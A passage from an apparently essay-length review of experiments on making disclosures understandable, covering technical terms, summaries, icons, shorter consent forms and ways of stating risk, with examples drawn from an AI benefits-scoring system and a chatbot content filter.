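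More worryingly, readers given a glossary answered no more questions correctly than readers given no explanation, yet they felt they understood the text considerably better, and about as well as readers of the everyday version did. Kerwer and colleagues suspect that switching between the text and the glossary took up attention that readers needed for the message.

Some technical terms may be worth keeping. If "specificity" appears on the officer's screen every day, she needs to learn the word, and she will not learn it from a notice that avoids it. Kerwer and colleagues accept this exception, though they did not test whether people learn terms from a glossary. Until someone does, it is probably safer to explain the word in the sentence that uses it.

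Bullet points did not improve readers' knowledge, although readers found the complex summaries slightly easier with them. This suggests that reformatting a dense document may not be enough to help readers understand it.

People who read the short note on meta-analysis were more likely to know that the result came from many studies, and when a single new study contradicted the review, they were slightly more inclined to trust the review. The longer note also explained how meta-analyses can show that an effect is stronger in some circumstances than in others. But when the summary was complex, the longer note reduced the share of readers who understood the main message. One of the complex summaries reported that the researchers had looked for such a difference and found none, and Kerwer and colleagues think the note may have led people to expect one.

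A system card could mislead readers in the same way. If it opened with a long account of how testers search for dangerous behaviour, some readers might assume the testers had found some.

### Supplying the missing step

Text can use familiar words and simple sentences but omit a step that connects its ideas. *Beyond Readability* (Smith, Hetzel and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a mother who mentions that her daughter is "always thirsty", after which the doctor asks about weight loss. Readers who don't know that both can be signs of type 1 diabetes will wonder why the doctor changed the subject. A *coherent* text connects its ideas to each other and to what its readers already know.

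The researchers gave 80 staff, faculty and students at the University of Wisconsin-Madison two medical documents, a cardiologist's notes on a patient's visit and a description of a diabetes trial. Each participant received one of four versions:

- the original
- the original with dictionary definitions in pop-up balloons
- the original with pop-up definitions that a nurse had adapted to the context
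- a more coherent rewrite

To rewrite the visit notes, the nurse grouped the patient's problems into heart, diabetes and breathing, said whether test results were normal, and explained what the medicines were for. These changes lengthened the notes from 326 words to 1,219 and raised their Flesch-Kincaid grade from 9.5 to 11.3. Ten minutes after reading, participants wrote down what they remembered, as if telling someone who had never seen the document.

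The typical reader of the longer version recalled 25.5 ideas from the original notes, compared with 19 for readers of the original and dictionary versions combined, even though the longer text was nearly four times the length and almost two grades harder by the formula.

This evidence is fragile. The team recruited the second half of the sample after deciding that the first 40 people were too few to show an effect, and extending a study in this way makes a positive result by chance more likely. The rewrite did not significantly improve answers to direct questions or reduce errors. Rewriting the other document, a description of the diabetes trial, lengthened it from 108 words to 394, but readers recalled hardly any more of it. Smith and colleagues concluded that the original was so difficult, and so short, that none of their changes could make it easier.

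Neither set of pop-up definitions made a clear difference, although with 20 people per version the study could have detected only a large one. Some dictionary definitions were useless to a lay reader. The entry for the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), for example, begins with its chemical formula. The nurse's definitions, written for the context, should have avoided that problem but still produced no significant gain. Kerwer and colleagues later suggested that pop-ups might work better than a glossary at the end, but this small study gives little reason to expect it.

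Smith and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that extra connections in a text mainly help readers who know little about the subject. Well-informed readers sometimes learn more from a text with gaps, because they have to think harder to fill them. The city's data team may therefore gain nothing from explanations that the officer needs.

The officer learned from the plain rewrite in the previous section that the system makes more mistakes when a person's income goes up and down, but not why. If the vendor's tests support it, the rewrite could add: "Many of these people are honest casual workers. The system often flags them because their pay changes from week to week." This makes the rewrite longer, but when making her decision she would no longer have to guess which way the mistakes tend to go or what to look for in the file.

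### Why the results differ

The effects differ partly because some texts had more to fix. Contracts are full of nested clauses that make them hard to follow, and an editor can remove these. Patient information from a good publisher probably contains few nested clauses, and shortening its sentences does little for readers who could already follow them. The visit notes were hard to understand because a cardiologist had written them for colleagues who knew what the results meant.

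The studies also tested understanding in different ways. The contract experiments relied heavily on recall, and if nested clauses overload working memory, recall tests should show the largest benefit from removing them. An officer who can reread the notice may gain less accuracy from plainer wording but save more time. In the Australian trial, many people already knew some of the answers. Kerwer and colleagues mostly asked about the main message, which readers are likely to understand from almost any version. Questions about a less prominent detail, such as a limitation in the third paragraph, might have shown a larger difference between versions.

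The evidence that reading grade by itself matters little is good. A six-grade gap made no measurable difference in Australia, and in Wisconsin recall improved as the grade rose. Nested clauses, unexplained terms and missing background may matter more. The case is strongest for nested clauses, though it comes from one group of researchers and one kind of document. Their results are also harder to interpret because removing a nested clause often leaves two shorter sentences, which lowers the grade too. But shorter sentences did not help the Australian or Navy readers, so the nesting is the more likely cause of difficulty.

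The evidence supports replacing technical terms, but not adding a glossary at the end. The case for adding background is the weakest. The short note on meta-analysis taught people the fact it explained, but the longer note did harm, and the Wisconsin rewrite worked for only one of two documents. The content of the added background seems to matter more than its length. An editor has to find out which step readers are missing, and the ten interviews described earlier are an inexpensive way to do that.

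None of these trials varied all three features separately while holding the grade constant. A vendor with many city customers could do so with eight versions of one notice, covering every combination of nested or untangled sentences, technical or everyday terms, and background or none. Half of the readers would see untangled sentences, half everyday terms and half the background, so each person's answers would count towards all three comparisons. The 770 officers needed to detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent on one question would therefore be enough for all three, provided that no feature strongly changed the effect of another.

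Even a successful rewrite may fall well short of the target in the earlier example, where the city wanted nine in ten officers to know what a flag means. In Kerwer and colleagues' experiment, 69 per cent of answers about the main message were right when everyday words replaced technical terms. Allowing for lucky guesses among the four options, only about 58 per cent reflected knowledge.

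## Do summaries, icons and shorter documents help?

An editor can also change how many sentences a document has, where they appear and what surrounds them, with little rewording. *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a literature review by the Behavioural Insights Team for the UK government, listed summaries, shortening, icons and click-to-expand sections among the promising ways to help people understand contracts and privacy policies. The company then tested them in six randomised online trials with 7,953 people in the UK in 2018, which it reported in *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019).

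In each trial, participants saw one of four versions of an invented firm's web pages and then answered eight multiple-choice questions. The researchers told them that questions would follow and paid about 10p for each right answer, so participants had more reason to read than most shoppers do. The second trial mainly measured whether people opened a document at all. For the other five, the table shows the percentage difference between each group's average score and the average for people who saw the ordinary version.

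| Document | Change | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's terms, behind a link | Full terms in a scrolling box | +26.3 |
| | Four key terms with icons | +33.9 |
| | Four key terms as questions and answers | +36.0 |
| Insurance comparison site's privacy policy | Key points in click-to-expand layers | −4.2, not significant |
| | Pop-up explanations as people fill in a form | +8.9 |
| | Key points in boxes with icons | +6.8 |
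| Social media privacy policy, 1,900 words | Icons throughout | −7.7 |
| | Examples about a user called Sam | No significant change |
| | Boxes for opting in and out | No significant change |
| Phone contract, 1,440 words | Cut to 700 words | No significant change |
| | Cut to 700 words, with emoji | No significant change |
| | Cut to 700 words, with a summary table | No significant change |
| Room-sharing terms, 1,000 words | Shorter words and sentences | No significant change |
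| | Worked examples | No significant change |
| | Interactive slider for cancellation fees | No significant change |

### Text behind a link

All the large gains came from the first trial, in which people pretended to buy a T-shirt. When the terms were behind a link next to a box that buyers had to tick, buyers averaged 3.4 right answers out of 8. Those who saw four key terms with icons beside the box averaged 4.6. A third group saw the full terms in a scrolling box on the same page, with no summary, and averaged 0.9 more right answers than the link group. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore seems to have come from showing people the terms without making them click. Comparing the icons only with the link would have overstated the icons' effect.

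In the second trial, most people did not open a shop's privacy policy, even though they could earn money on it. When the sign-up page offered the policy in the usual way, 16 per cent opened it. A message that this was their last chance to see it before signing up raised the figure to about 23 per cent, and a button saying that it took less than five minutes to read raised it to 33 per cent.

Some of the comprehension results from this trial are hard to believe. The best scores, 22 per cent higher than with the ordinary version, came from people whose button addressed them by name, although they were hardly more likely to have opened the policy. Among people who never opened it, scores also differed between the groups. The Behavioural Insights Team could not explain this and suggested chance as one possibility, which is a reason to be cautious about the smaller effects in the table.

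The welfare department could copy the time estimate at no cost. Its two-page notice has perhaps 800 words, which most adults can read in under four minutes, and the email could say so. The vendor's sixty pages would take about an hour and forty minutes. The trial does not show whether an honest estimate that long would put readers off, a doubt the researchers also raised.

### Icons and layers

Putting text in layers keeps the page short without removing anything, but it did not appear to help readers in the third trial. People looked for pet insurance on a comparison site, and one version put the key points of its privacy policy under seven headings that opened with a click. Readers of that version did slightly worse overall and about 8 per cent worse on the points inside the layers, though that result was only weakly significant. The researchers suspect that seven clicks were too many.

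Pop-up explanations did better. They appeared as people typed in each piece of personal data and described what the site would do with it. The only clear improvement was on parts of the policy that the pop-ups did not cover. The researchers guess that the pop-ups made people more careful.

Adding icons or emoji did not help in the two trials where the team changed nothing else. Emoji made no difference to scores on the shortened phone contract, and icons in the social media policy lowered scores by 7.7 per cent, perhaps because there were too many of them in an already dense text. The comparison site did better with icons, but that version also broke a paragraph into seven boxes, which may have produced the gain.

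Asking readers whether a design had helped them would not have revealed these results, because people's confidence in their understanding had little correlation with their actual scores. The correlation was 0.02 in the third trial and 0.12 in the fourth.

### Cutting a document in half

For the phone contract, the team cut 1,440 words to about 700 by removing repetition and padding. Readers of the shorter version answered an average of 0.04 more questions correctly, with a margin of error from 0.2 fewer to 0.25 more. The cut was still worth making, because people learned about as much from about three minutes of reading as from five and a half.

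Consent forms for medical research are much longer, so cutting them might help more. *Parental Comprehension of Standard and Simplified Information Consent Forms* (Lord, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a children's hospital in Montreal. The researchers wrote a 22-page form for an invented diabetes drug and a version with 45 per cent fewer words, more bullet points and extra diagrams. Parents had a day to read one of the two and then answered 25 questions without it. The average score was 17.9 with the shorter form and 17.8 with the longer one. With the shorter form, 56 per cent of parents reached the researchers' pass mark of 75 per cent, compared with 46 per cent with the longer one, but with 150 parents this difference could easily be chance.

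*A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, an earlier study by Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, tested a larger cut on people joining a large international HIV study and found a similar result. According to MDedge's *Simplifying consent forms doesn't affect patient comprehension*, the concise form was almost 70 per cent shorter, at 1,821 words, and its readers understood as much as those given the standard form. Patients did understand more when researchers posted the form to them in advance and explained the study in person.

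A trial in the United States did find a clear gain. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, *Clinical Trials*, 2026) started from a 21-page form that a drug company had used in a real stroke study. The researchers wrote a medium-length version and a short one, which they based on a summary template from the US Food and Drug Administration. Each of 334 members of a US survey panel read one form and answered 14 questions without being able to look back.

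| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Right answers, all questions | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood that chance decides who gets which treatment | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |

The medium form did significantly better than the other two. The three-page form did about as well as the 21-page one, though its text was one-fifth as long, but its readers more often wanted to know more about the study's procedures. A form that short probably leaves out some of the information needed to answer the questions.

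Emanuel's American team cut 44 per cent of the words to make the medium form, almost exactly the share that Lord's team cut in Montreal, so the size of the cut cannot explain why only Emanuel's form succeeded. The Montreal form stayed at a reading level of grade 11 to 12 and kept about 1,500 words of compulsory legal clauses unchanged. Emanuel's team simplified the language throughout, drew timelines of the clinic visits and put the risks in tables. The tables probably helped people answer the question about the most common risk, where the share of right answers more than doubled. The easier language may have helped too, but the team made all the changes at once, so the trial could not measure the effect of each.

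It is also unclear whether redesign helps the readers who most need it. Emanuel and colleagues report that the medium form did not improve comprehension among less educated participants, although it did no harm. In the British trials, people with no qualifications beyond the exams taken at 16 scored 10.5 per cent higher with the phone contract's summary table and 16.9 per cent higher with the simpler room-sharing terms. The Behavioural Insights Team warns against relying on these figures because it chose to analyse this group after seeing the main results, and because the gains disappear when the group includes people with A-levels, the exams taken at 18.

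### Notices that people don't read

The participants in these trials knew they would be tested. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) gave people a more ordinary reason to read by asking them for embarrassing information. A market research firm ran an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, with a privacy notice before the questions. Respondents saw one of six versions of the same policy, as the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* explains. The best version followed all the standard advice, with clear titles, concrete examples, active language and an easy font, while the worst followed none of it. A control group saw a blank screen.

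The policy was alarming because it said that the researchers would sell the answers, pass them to insurance companies and not keep them secure. The better versions had little or no effect on what people understood, what they expected their rights to be or how much they disclosed. Respondents were satisfied with the policy, including those who had seen the blank screen. *The Failure of Transparency* (Ben-Shahar, 2017), testimony to the US Congress, adds that a short warning box in the style of a nutrition label did no better.

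Ben-Shahar had already published a book against disclosure and worried that readers would distrust a finding that agreed with it. The two researchers therefore circulated a draft of their paper before collecting any data, which makes it harder to suspect them of choosing their analysis to get that finding. Most respondents apparently didn't read the notice, so we can learn little from the result about whether good wording helps people who do. It is good evidence, though, that better wording alone doesn't make people start reading.

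Close reading may not be enough either. The University of Chicago Law School also describes an experiment by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler, who asked 1,441 Americans to read extracts from Facebook's and Google's policies. Some extracts stated plainly that the companies used facial recognition or scanned emails, while others were so vague that lawyers had judged them inadequate. People appeared to read the extracts carefully, but the wording made no measurable difference. Many thought they had agreed to these practices in either case, probably because they already assumed that such companies are allowed to do as they like. A benefits officer who is sure that computers are accurate might likewise disregard a plain sentence about errors.

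### Is disclosure worth fixing?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that laws forcing companies to hand out standard information regularly fail to improve people's decisions, whatever form the information takes. For such a law to work, legislators must ask for the right facts, companies must present them well, and readers must find, understand and use them, and they think all of this rarely happens together. They also think that disclosure laws do harm by crowding out better regulation. They object to the standard package that a legislator orders in advance, though they accept that information can help people. Such a package is a fair description of the instructions that the European Union's AI Act requires.

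Ben-Shahar thinks simplification does not make disclosure work. Unfamiliar decisions are complicated, so a text that covers all the risks is unmanageable, and a shorter one leaves some out. A clearer notice also still has to compete with many others for people's time. Ben-Shahar cites an estimate that a typical person would need 76 full working days to read one year's privacy policies.

People who design disclosures reply, reasonably, that hardly anyone tests these documents on readers before issuing them. The most impressive example of testing comes from American mortgages, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US government agency, had to merge two overlapping sets of forms. The designers tested drafts on readers in ten rounds over a year and a half, according to their article for STC, the Society for Technical Communication. Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before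 You Owe* (2013) then compared the new forms with the old. Readers of the new forms gave 28.8 per cent more correct answers about a sample mortgage, with a margin of error of 4.7 points, as the CFPB's *A final rule that makes mortgage disclosure better for consumers* reports. The designers were evaluating their own work for the agency that had commissioned it, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

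In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, Bubb (2015) accepts much of their criticism but rejects their remedy. He wants regulators to test each disclosure and keep those that work. Bubb also notes that when Starbucks posted calorie counts, average calories per purchase fell by 6 per cent, although customers' knowledge of the counts did not measurably improve. That result is good enough if the aim is for people to eat less, but an officer has to know which scores to doubt.

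Each side can explain part of the evidence. The pessimists' view fits the 84 per cent who left a privacy policy unopened, the respondents who were content with a blank screen, and the long texts that neither icons nor sliders improved. The designers' view fits the mortgage forms, the 14-page consent form and the plain-English contracts in the previous section. In each of these cases, people rebuilt a document and then tested it on readers who had to read it.

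The two sides also disagree about what counts as success. For designers, 29 per cent more right answers is enough. According to Bubb, Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that some disclosures improve understanding but say that readers still know far too little to decide well. The British trials support them on this point, since readers of the best version in the table averaged about 4.6 right answers out of 8. Readers of the medium consent form did better, at 79 per cent, but nearly a third of them could not name the drug's most common risk.

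For AI systems, the pessimists are probably right about claimants and voters, who see a notice once, among hundreds of others. Their argument is weaker for the benefits officer, because she uses one system every day, her employer can give her an hour to read about it, and somebody can check later whether she has understood.

### Who chooses what to leave out?

The fifth British trial clearly illustrated Ben-Shahar's dilemma about short and full texts. One version of the phone contract had a seven-point summary table above the shortened terms, which contained the answers to five of the eight questions. Readers scored 7.3 per cent higher on those five questions and 6.9 per cent lower on the other three, presumably because many of them read the table and skimmed the rest. Worked examples had a similar effect in the sixth trial. Scores rose by 9.6 per cent on the four questions the examples covered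 and fell slightly, but not significantly, on the others.

In the first trial, by contrast, summaries did no harm to the terms they left out, probably because those terms were behind a link that most people would have ignored anyway. A summary draws attention from other text only if people would otherwise have read that text. By this reasoning, the city loses little by putting a one-page summary in front of the vendor's sixty pages, which the officer would not have opened anyway. It should be more careful about adding a summary box to the two-page notice, which she might read to the end.

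Suppose 60 in 100 officers would learn each important fact from the current notice. If a summary box had the same effect as the table in the phone contract, about 64 would learn each fact inside the box and 56 would learn each fact outside it. The box would be worth adding if it included the fact that fewer than one in three flagged claims are faulty, but not if it gave the system's accuracy as 90 per cent and left the information about irregular incomes on the second page.

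A link to the full document is a poor remedy for what a summary leaves out. On the insurance site, only one person in ten opened the full policy. Emanuel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who received a short summary with a full consent form routinely ignored the full form. Most readers therefore see only what the summary's writer chose to include.

If that person works for the vendor, the vendor has a stake in the choice. In the phone contract trial, the summary table raised people's trust in the company, but people who understood the terms better tended to trust it less. On the insurance site, trust and interest fell when the key points came with icons, including a pound sign. The researchers suspect that readers had understood how the site made money from their data. A company that saw this result in its own tests would have a reason to remove the pound sign, even if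 it helped readers understand.

Shorter texts can also make people more willing to agree. ILCN, a lung cancer news site, describes a study of 240 cancer patients in which 84 per cent were willing to join a trial after reading a 2,000-word form, against 73 per cent after a 6,000-word one. The effect may not be general, because the American stroke forms showed no significant difference and a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Even so, a sales team that had seen the first result would probably ask for the shorter form to get more people to agree.

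An alternative is to let readers choose what a document includes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked potential participants in an asthma trial which parts of its consent form mattered to them, then built a new form around the answers. The new form was 86 per cent shorter, and patients understood it as well as the original and found it more engaging. Most professional editors who have cut documents this much have had worse results.

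But readers can only ask for facts they know they lack. A patient knows that drugs have side effects and will ask about them, but an officer who has read "90 per cent accurate" may think she already has the error rate and never ask what share of flagged claims are faulty. So someone who knows how the system fails has to list the candidate facts, and officers and claimants can then say which would change what they do. Someone who does not profit from the sale, such as the city or a regulator, should make the final choice.

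The city should test officers on both what the summary contains and what it omits, and report the results separately. In the phone contract trial, the summary table changed the total score by only a tenth of a question, so the total alone would have made the table look harmless.

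## How should the size of a risk be stated?

A one-page summary for the benefits officer has to include how often the system is wrong. She can understand every word of that statement and still misjudge the risk if it leaves out a quantity, because she will guess the missing number. One officer may take "Errors are unlikely" to mean one claim in a thousand, and another may take it to mean one in five. "The update cuts false alarms by a fifth" leaves out how many false alarms there were before. "The system catches 80 per cent of faulty claims" leaves out what share of flagged claims are faulty.

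### Words or numbers

Researchers have studied this most closely in climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives ordinary words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90 per cent, "likely" above 66, "unlikely" below 33 and "very unlikely" below 10. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 people at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and estimate the probability that its authors had in mind. A quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent.

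Letting some participants click to open the official definitions at any time helped only slightly. Printing the range beside each term worked better, cutting the share of estimates outside the official range from 53 to 41 per cent. Kerwer and colleagues' glossary had failed in a similar way to the clickable definitions, so the number should probably appear in the sentence itself.

Readers did worst with "very unlikely". Their typical estimate was 33 per cent without the printed range and 17 per cent with it, both well above 10 per cent. The wording of the test sentences may partly explain this. The researchers had reversed four of the IPCC's statements to get enough examples of low probabilities, and one of the reversed statements said it was very unlikely that heatwaves would not become more frequent.

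Budescu and others later repeated the test with over 11,000 people in 24 countries. According to Fordham University, most took a "very likely" statement to mean about 70 per cent, and adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even then, only 40 per cent of people gave answers matching the IPCC's definitions. Budescu suspects that some readers could not set aside their own opinions about the climate, and an officer with firm opinions about computers may have the same trouble.

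The wording of a probability can also affect whether readers focus on the event happening or not happening. In an experiment reported by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, people in the UK put "unlikely" at about 24 per cent and "there is a small possibility" at about 19 per cent. But when asked to complete the sentence with a reason, 97 per cent of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20 per cent of those who saw "a small possibility". Participants were also more likely to think that a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues. In another of the experiments, a numerical range drew attention to the chance that the event would happen, much as "a small probability" did. A vendor could therefore use "unlikely" to reassure the officer without saying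 anything false.

The IPCC's vocabulary is also too coarse for many AI systems. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 per cent. The term would apply both to a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to one request in a thousand and to one that does so once in a million. At a million requests a day, the first would give about a thousand dangerous answers and the second about one.

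### Half of what?

An advertisement for the cholesterol drug Lipitor said that it cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) reports that over four years, 2.8 per cent of people had a stroke without the drug and 1.5 per cent with it. "Nearly half" is the *relative* reduction, the share of the original risk that the drug removes. The *absolute* reduction is the difference between the two rates, 1.3 percentage points. The *number needed to treat* is 1 divided by the absolute reduction (1/0.013), which means that about 77 people must take the drug for four years to prevent one stroke.

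Training doesn't protect people from being swayed by how a risk is worded. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) describes a survey of doctors in Geneva and recent hospital patients, who interpreted an invented trial in which 96 per cent of people survived on a new drug and 94 per cent on an old one. The same result can also be stated as a fall in deaths from 6 to 4 per cent, or as a third fewer deaths. The wording biased doctors about as much as patients. People judged the drug most accurately when they saw survival, deaths and the relative reduction together.

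Some readers can use a relative figure if they also know the starting risk, but most can't. In *A randomized comparison of patients' understanding of number needed to treat*, researchers gave patients a starting risk and asked them to work out what a drug would do to it. Only 21 per cent answered correctly with a relative reduction, 17 per cent with an absolute one, 7 per cent with a combination of formats and 6 per cent with the number needed to treat. The combination may have done badly in this study because patients had to calculate, and the extra figures gave them more ways to go wrong. Since about four in five failed with even the best format, writers should do the calculation themselves and state both the starting risk and the resulting risk.

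For the benefits officer, a fifth fewer false alarms would mean that the system wrongly flags 76 of 950 sound claims instead of 95, which lowers the false alarm rate from 10 to 8 per cent. The system would then flag 116 claims in total, of which 40 are faulty, so the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 30 to 34 per cent.

### The drug facts box

Schwartz and Woloshin's remedy for drug advertising is a one-page table, the *drug facts box*. It lists the main benefits and side effects and shows how often each occurs with the drug and without it.

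They and their colleague Gilbert Welch tested the box in two randomised trials, published in 2009. Wiencke describes the trials in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, an article for the researchers' medical school magazine. Participants received advertisements for two drugs, along with either facts boxes or the standard small-print summaries. They were aged 35 to 70 and answered by post, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now.

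| Trial | Participants | What they had to know | Right with the box | Right with the standard summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 231 | Which drug was much more effective | 70% | 8% |
| Heart disease | 219 | How far one drug lowered the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |

In the heart disease trial, 65 per cent of people without the box overestimated that drug's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

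These gains are far larger than those from any rewording in the earlier sections, but the table was compared with standard material that gave no figures for how well the drugs worked. Readers of that material had to guess. The trials show that most adults can use numbers in a well-made table, but not that this table is better than another way of presenting the same numbers.

The column for people without the drug is useful for side effects too. If 10 in 100 users get headaches, a reader will blame the drug unless the next column shows that 9 in 100 people get them without it. A box can also report the lack of a benefit. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces a box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, which states that the two main trials together found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning. The box also gives the rate of brain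 swelling or bleeding.

A box for the city's scoring system would need the same two columns. The first would show how many honest claimants officers send to an investigator with the score, and the second how many they send without it. The vendor can't fill in the second column from tests of its software alone, because that number depends on how officers decide without the score.

### Percentages and counts

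Suppose a chatbot has a filter that catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, and that 1 per cent of all requests are harmful. A reviewer wants to know what share of the flags are right. With percentages, the calculation is

0.90 × 0.01 ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.154

Few untrained people would know how to set that up. With counts, the reviewer can imagine 10,000 requests and follow them through the filter.

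| | As percentages | As counts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1% of all requests | 100 of 10,000 |
| Harmful requests that the filter flags | 90% of harmful requests | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless requests that the filter flags | 5% of harmless requests | 495 of 9,900 |
| Flags that are right | 15% of flags | 90 of 585 |

Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless ones produces most of the flags.

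Psychologists call such counts *natural frequencies*. The writer starts with one group of cases and divides it step by step, so the counts show how common each kind of case is. Writing "90 in 100 harmful requests and 5 in 100 harmless ones" only restates the percentages, because it makes the two groups look equally large.

This difference helps explain why the research seems to conflict. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) notes that one review that year found people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities, while an article on the benefits and harms of treatments concluded that natural frequencies were not the best format. He attributes the contradiction to different definitions of natural frequencies. A drug table gives simple rates, such as how many users get headaches, and readers don't need to calculate anything further, so counts have little advantage.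 In a trial reported by NEJM Clinician, nearly 3,000 US adults read drug tables in one of five number formats, including percentages and counts per thousand, and the groups averaged 13 to 14 correct answers out of 18.

Counts, or natural frequencies, help people solve problems like the filter, but most people still fail. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), which sought to reconcile twenty years of experiments, reported that 4 per cent of people solved such problems with probabilities and 24 per cent with natural frequencies. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found among 342 students that the gain went mainly to those already good with numbers.

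Those experiments asked people to work out the answer, but a disclosure can state it: "Of every 585 requests that the filter flags, 90 are harmful." The counts behind the figure are still worth including so that readers can check it or adapt it to their own office.

### Tables of right and wrong answers

Specialists usually report a filter's results in a *confusion matrix*, a table that sorts the filter's decisions into right and wrong ones. The filter's matrix is below, with the technical terms in brackets.

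| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
| Harmless | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 (true negatives) |

In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) tested such tables on lay readers, using results from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. Of the 102 people shown a standard table with only the technical terms, 98 per cent had trouble with the vocabulary. One interviewee wondered whether "positive" meant that the program had called someone high risk or that the person had reoffended.

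The researchers then gave 483 online participants one of five versions and asked 11 questions.

| Version | Right answers out of 11 | How easy it seemed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard table | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Table with everyday labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Tree diagram with everyday labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Bar chart with everyday labels | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Flow chart with everyday labels | 8.9 | 4.8 |

Labels such as "labeled high risk" and "reoffended" helped the most. The flow chart added another 0.7 correct answers on average, although readers found it no easier than the table. The tree and the bar chart did not clearly improve results overall.

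The labels may have helped partly because the questions used the same wording, such as "labeled high risk". They clearly improved answers to questions that asked readers to find a number, but not to the group of questions that included the share of "high risk" defendants who did not reoffend, which is the kind of question the benefits officer most needs help with. Readers averaged 2.6 out of 4 on that group with the standard table and 2.9 with the everyday labels. This is another reason to print the share of flags that are right in its own sentence.

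*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a short card with a full report on an AI system's risks and benefits. The 235 participants, who included AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public, each received one of the two documents and wrote an email for or against using the system. In all three groups, people with the card finished sooner and wrote better emails. But a good email doesn't prove that its writer judged the size of the risks correctly, so the result supports the card's overall design more than its way of presenting numbers.

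### Admitting uncertainty

The officer's figure of 30 per cent is an estimate. If it comes from a test on 1,000 claims, of which the system flagged 135, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 37 per cent because of chance alone. A vendor may fear that showing this range will make the system look unreliable.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found little reason for that fear. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a number, such as how many people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 with no caveat, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Across four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number slightly and had almost no effect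 on trust in its source, while the verbal caveat did more damage to both. The researchers also tested a range on 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article about unemployment. Readers noticed the uncertainty, and their trust did not measurably fall. In a later paper on pandemic statistics, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, write that a growing body of research points the same way.

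Readers can be right to trust an uncertain number less, but "could be higher or lower" reduces their trust without indicating how far it should fall. Ranges may only partly solve this. In the second experiment, the widest range people saw was four times as wide as the narrowest, but the width made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. The officer may therefore need the range in words as well: "The true figure could be as low as two in ten or nearly as high as four in ten."

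### A base rate that nobody has measured

Every version of the filter's results depends on the *base rate*, the share of all requests that are harmful. The next table changes the base rate and keeps the filter the same.

| Harmful requests in 10,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
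| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The last row matters because a developer might test a filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and truthfully report that 95 per cent of its flags were right. For a customer whose users rarely ask for anything harmful, nearly all of the same filter's flags would be wrong.

The customer can measure the share of flags that are correct by checking a sample of them. To learn how many harmful requests the filter missed, someone has to check a random sample of all requests, including those the filter let through, and the sample has to be large. If 10 of 1,000 sampled requests turn out to be harmful, the true base rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, which would put the share of correct flags between 8 and 25 per cent. Similarly, if the welfare department investigates only flagged claims, it will never learn how many faulty ones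 the system passed.

Counts, tables and ranges can't make up for a missing sample. A writer without one could still print the 2, 15 and 67 per cent rows and say that nobody knows which applies. Writing "the risk is low" instead would leave each reader to guess the base rate, and the studies of "unlikely" suggest that those guesses would differ widely.

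## Can a language model write the plain version?

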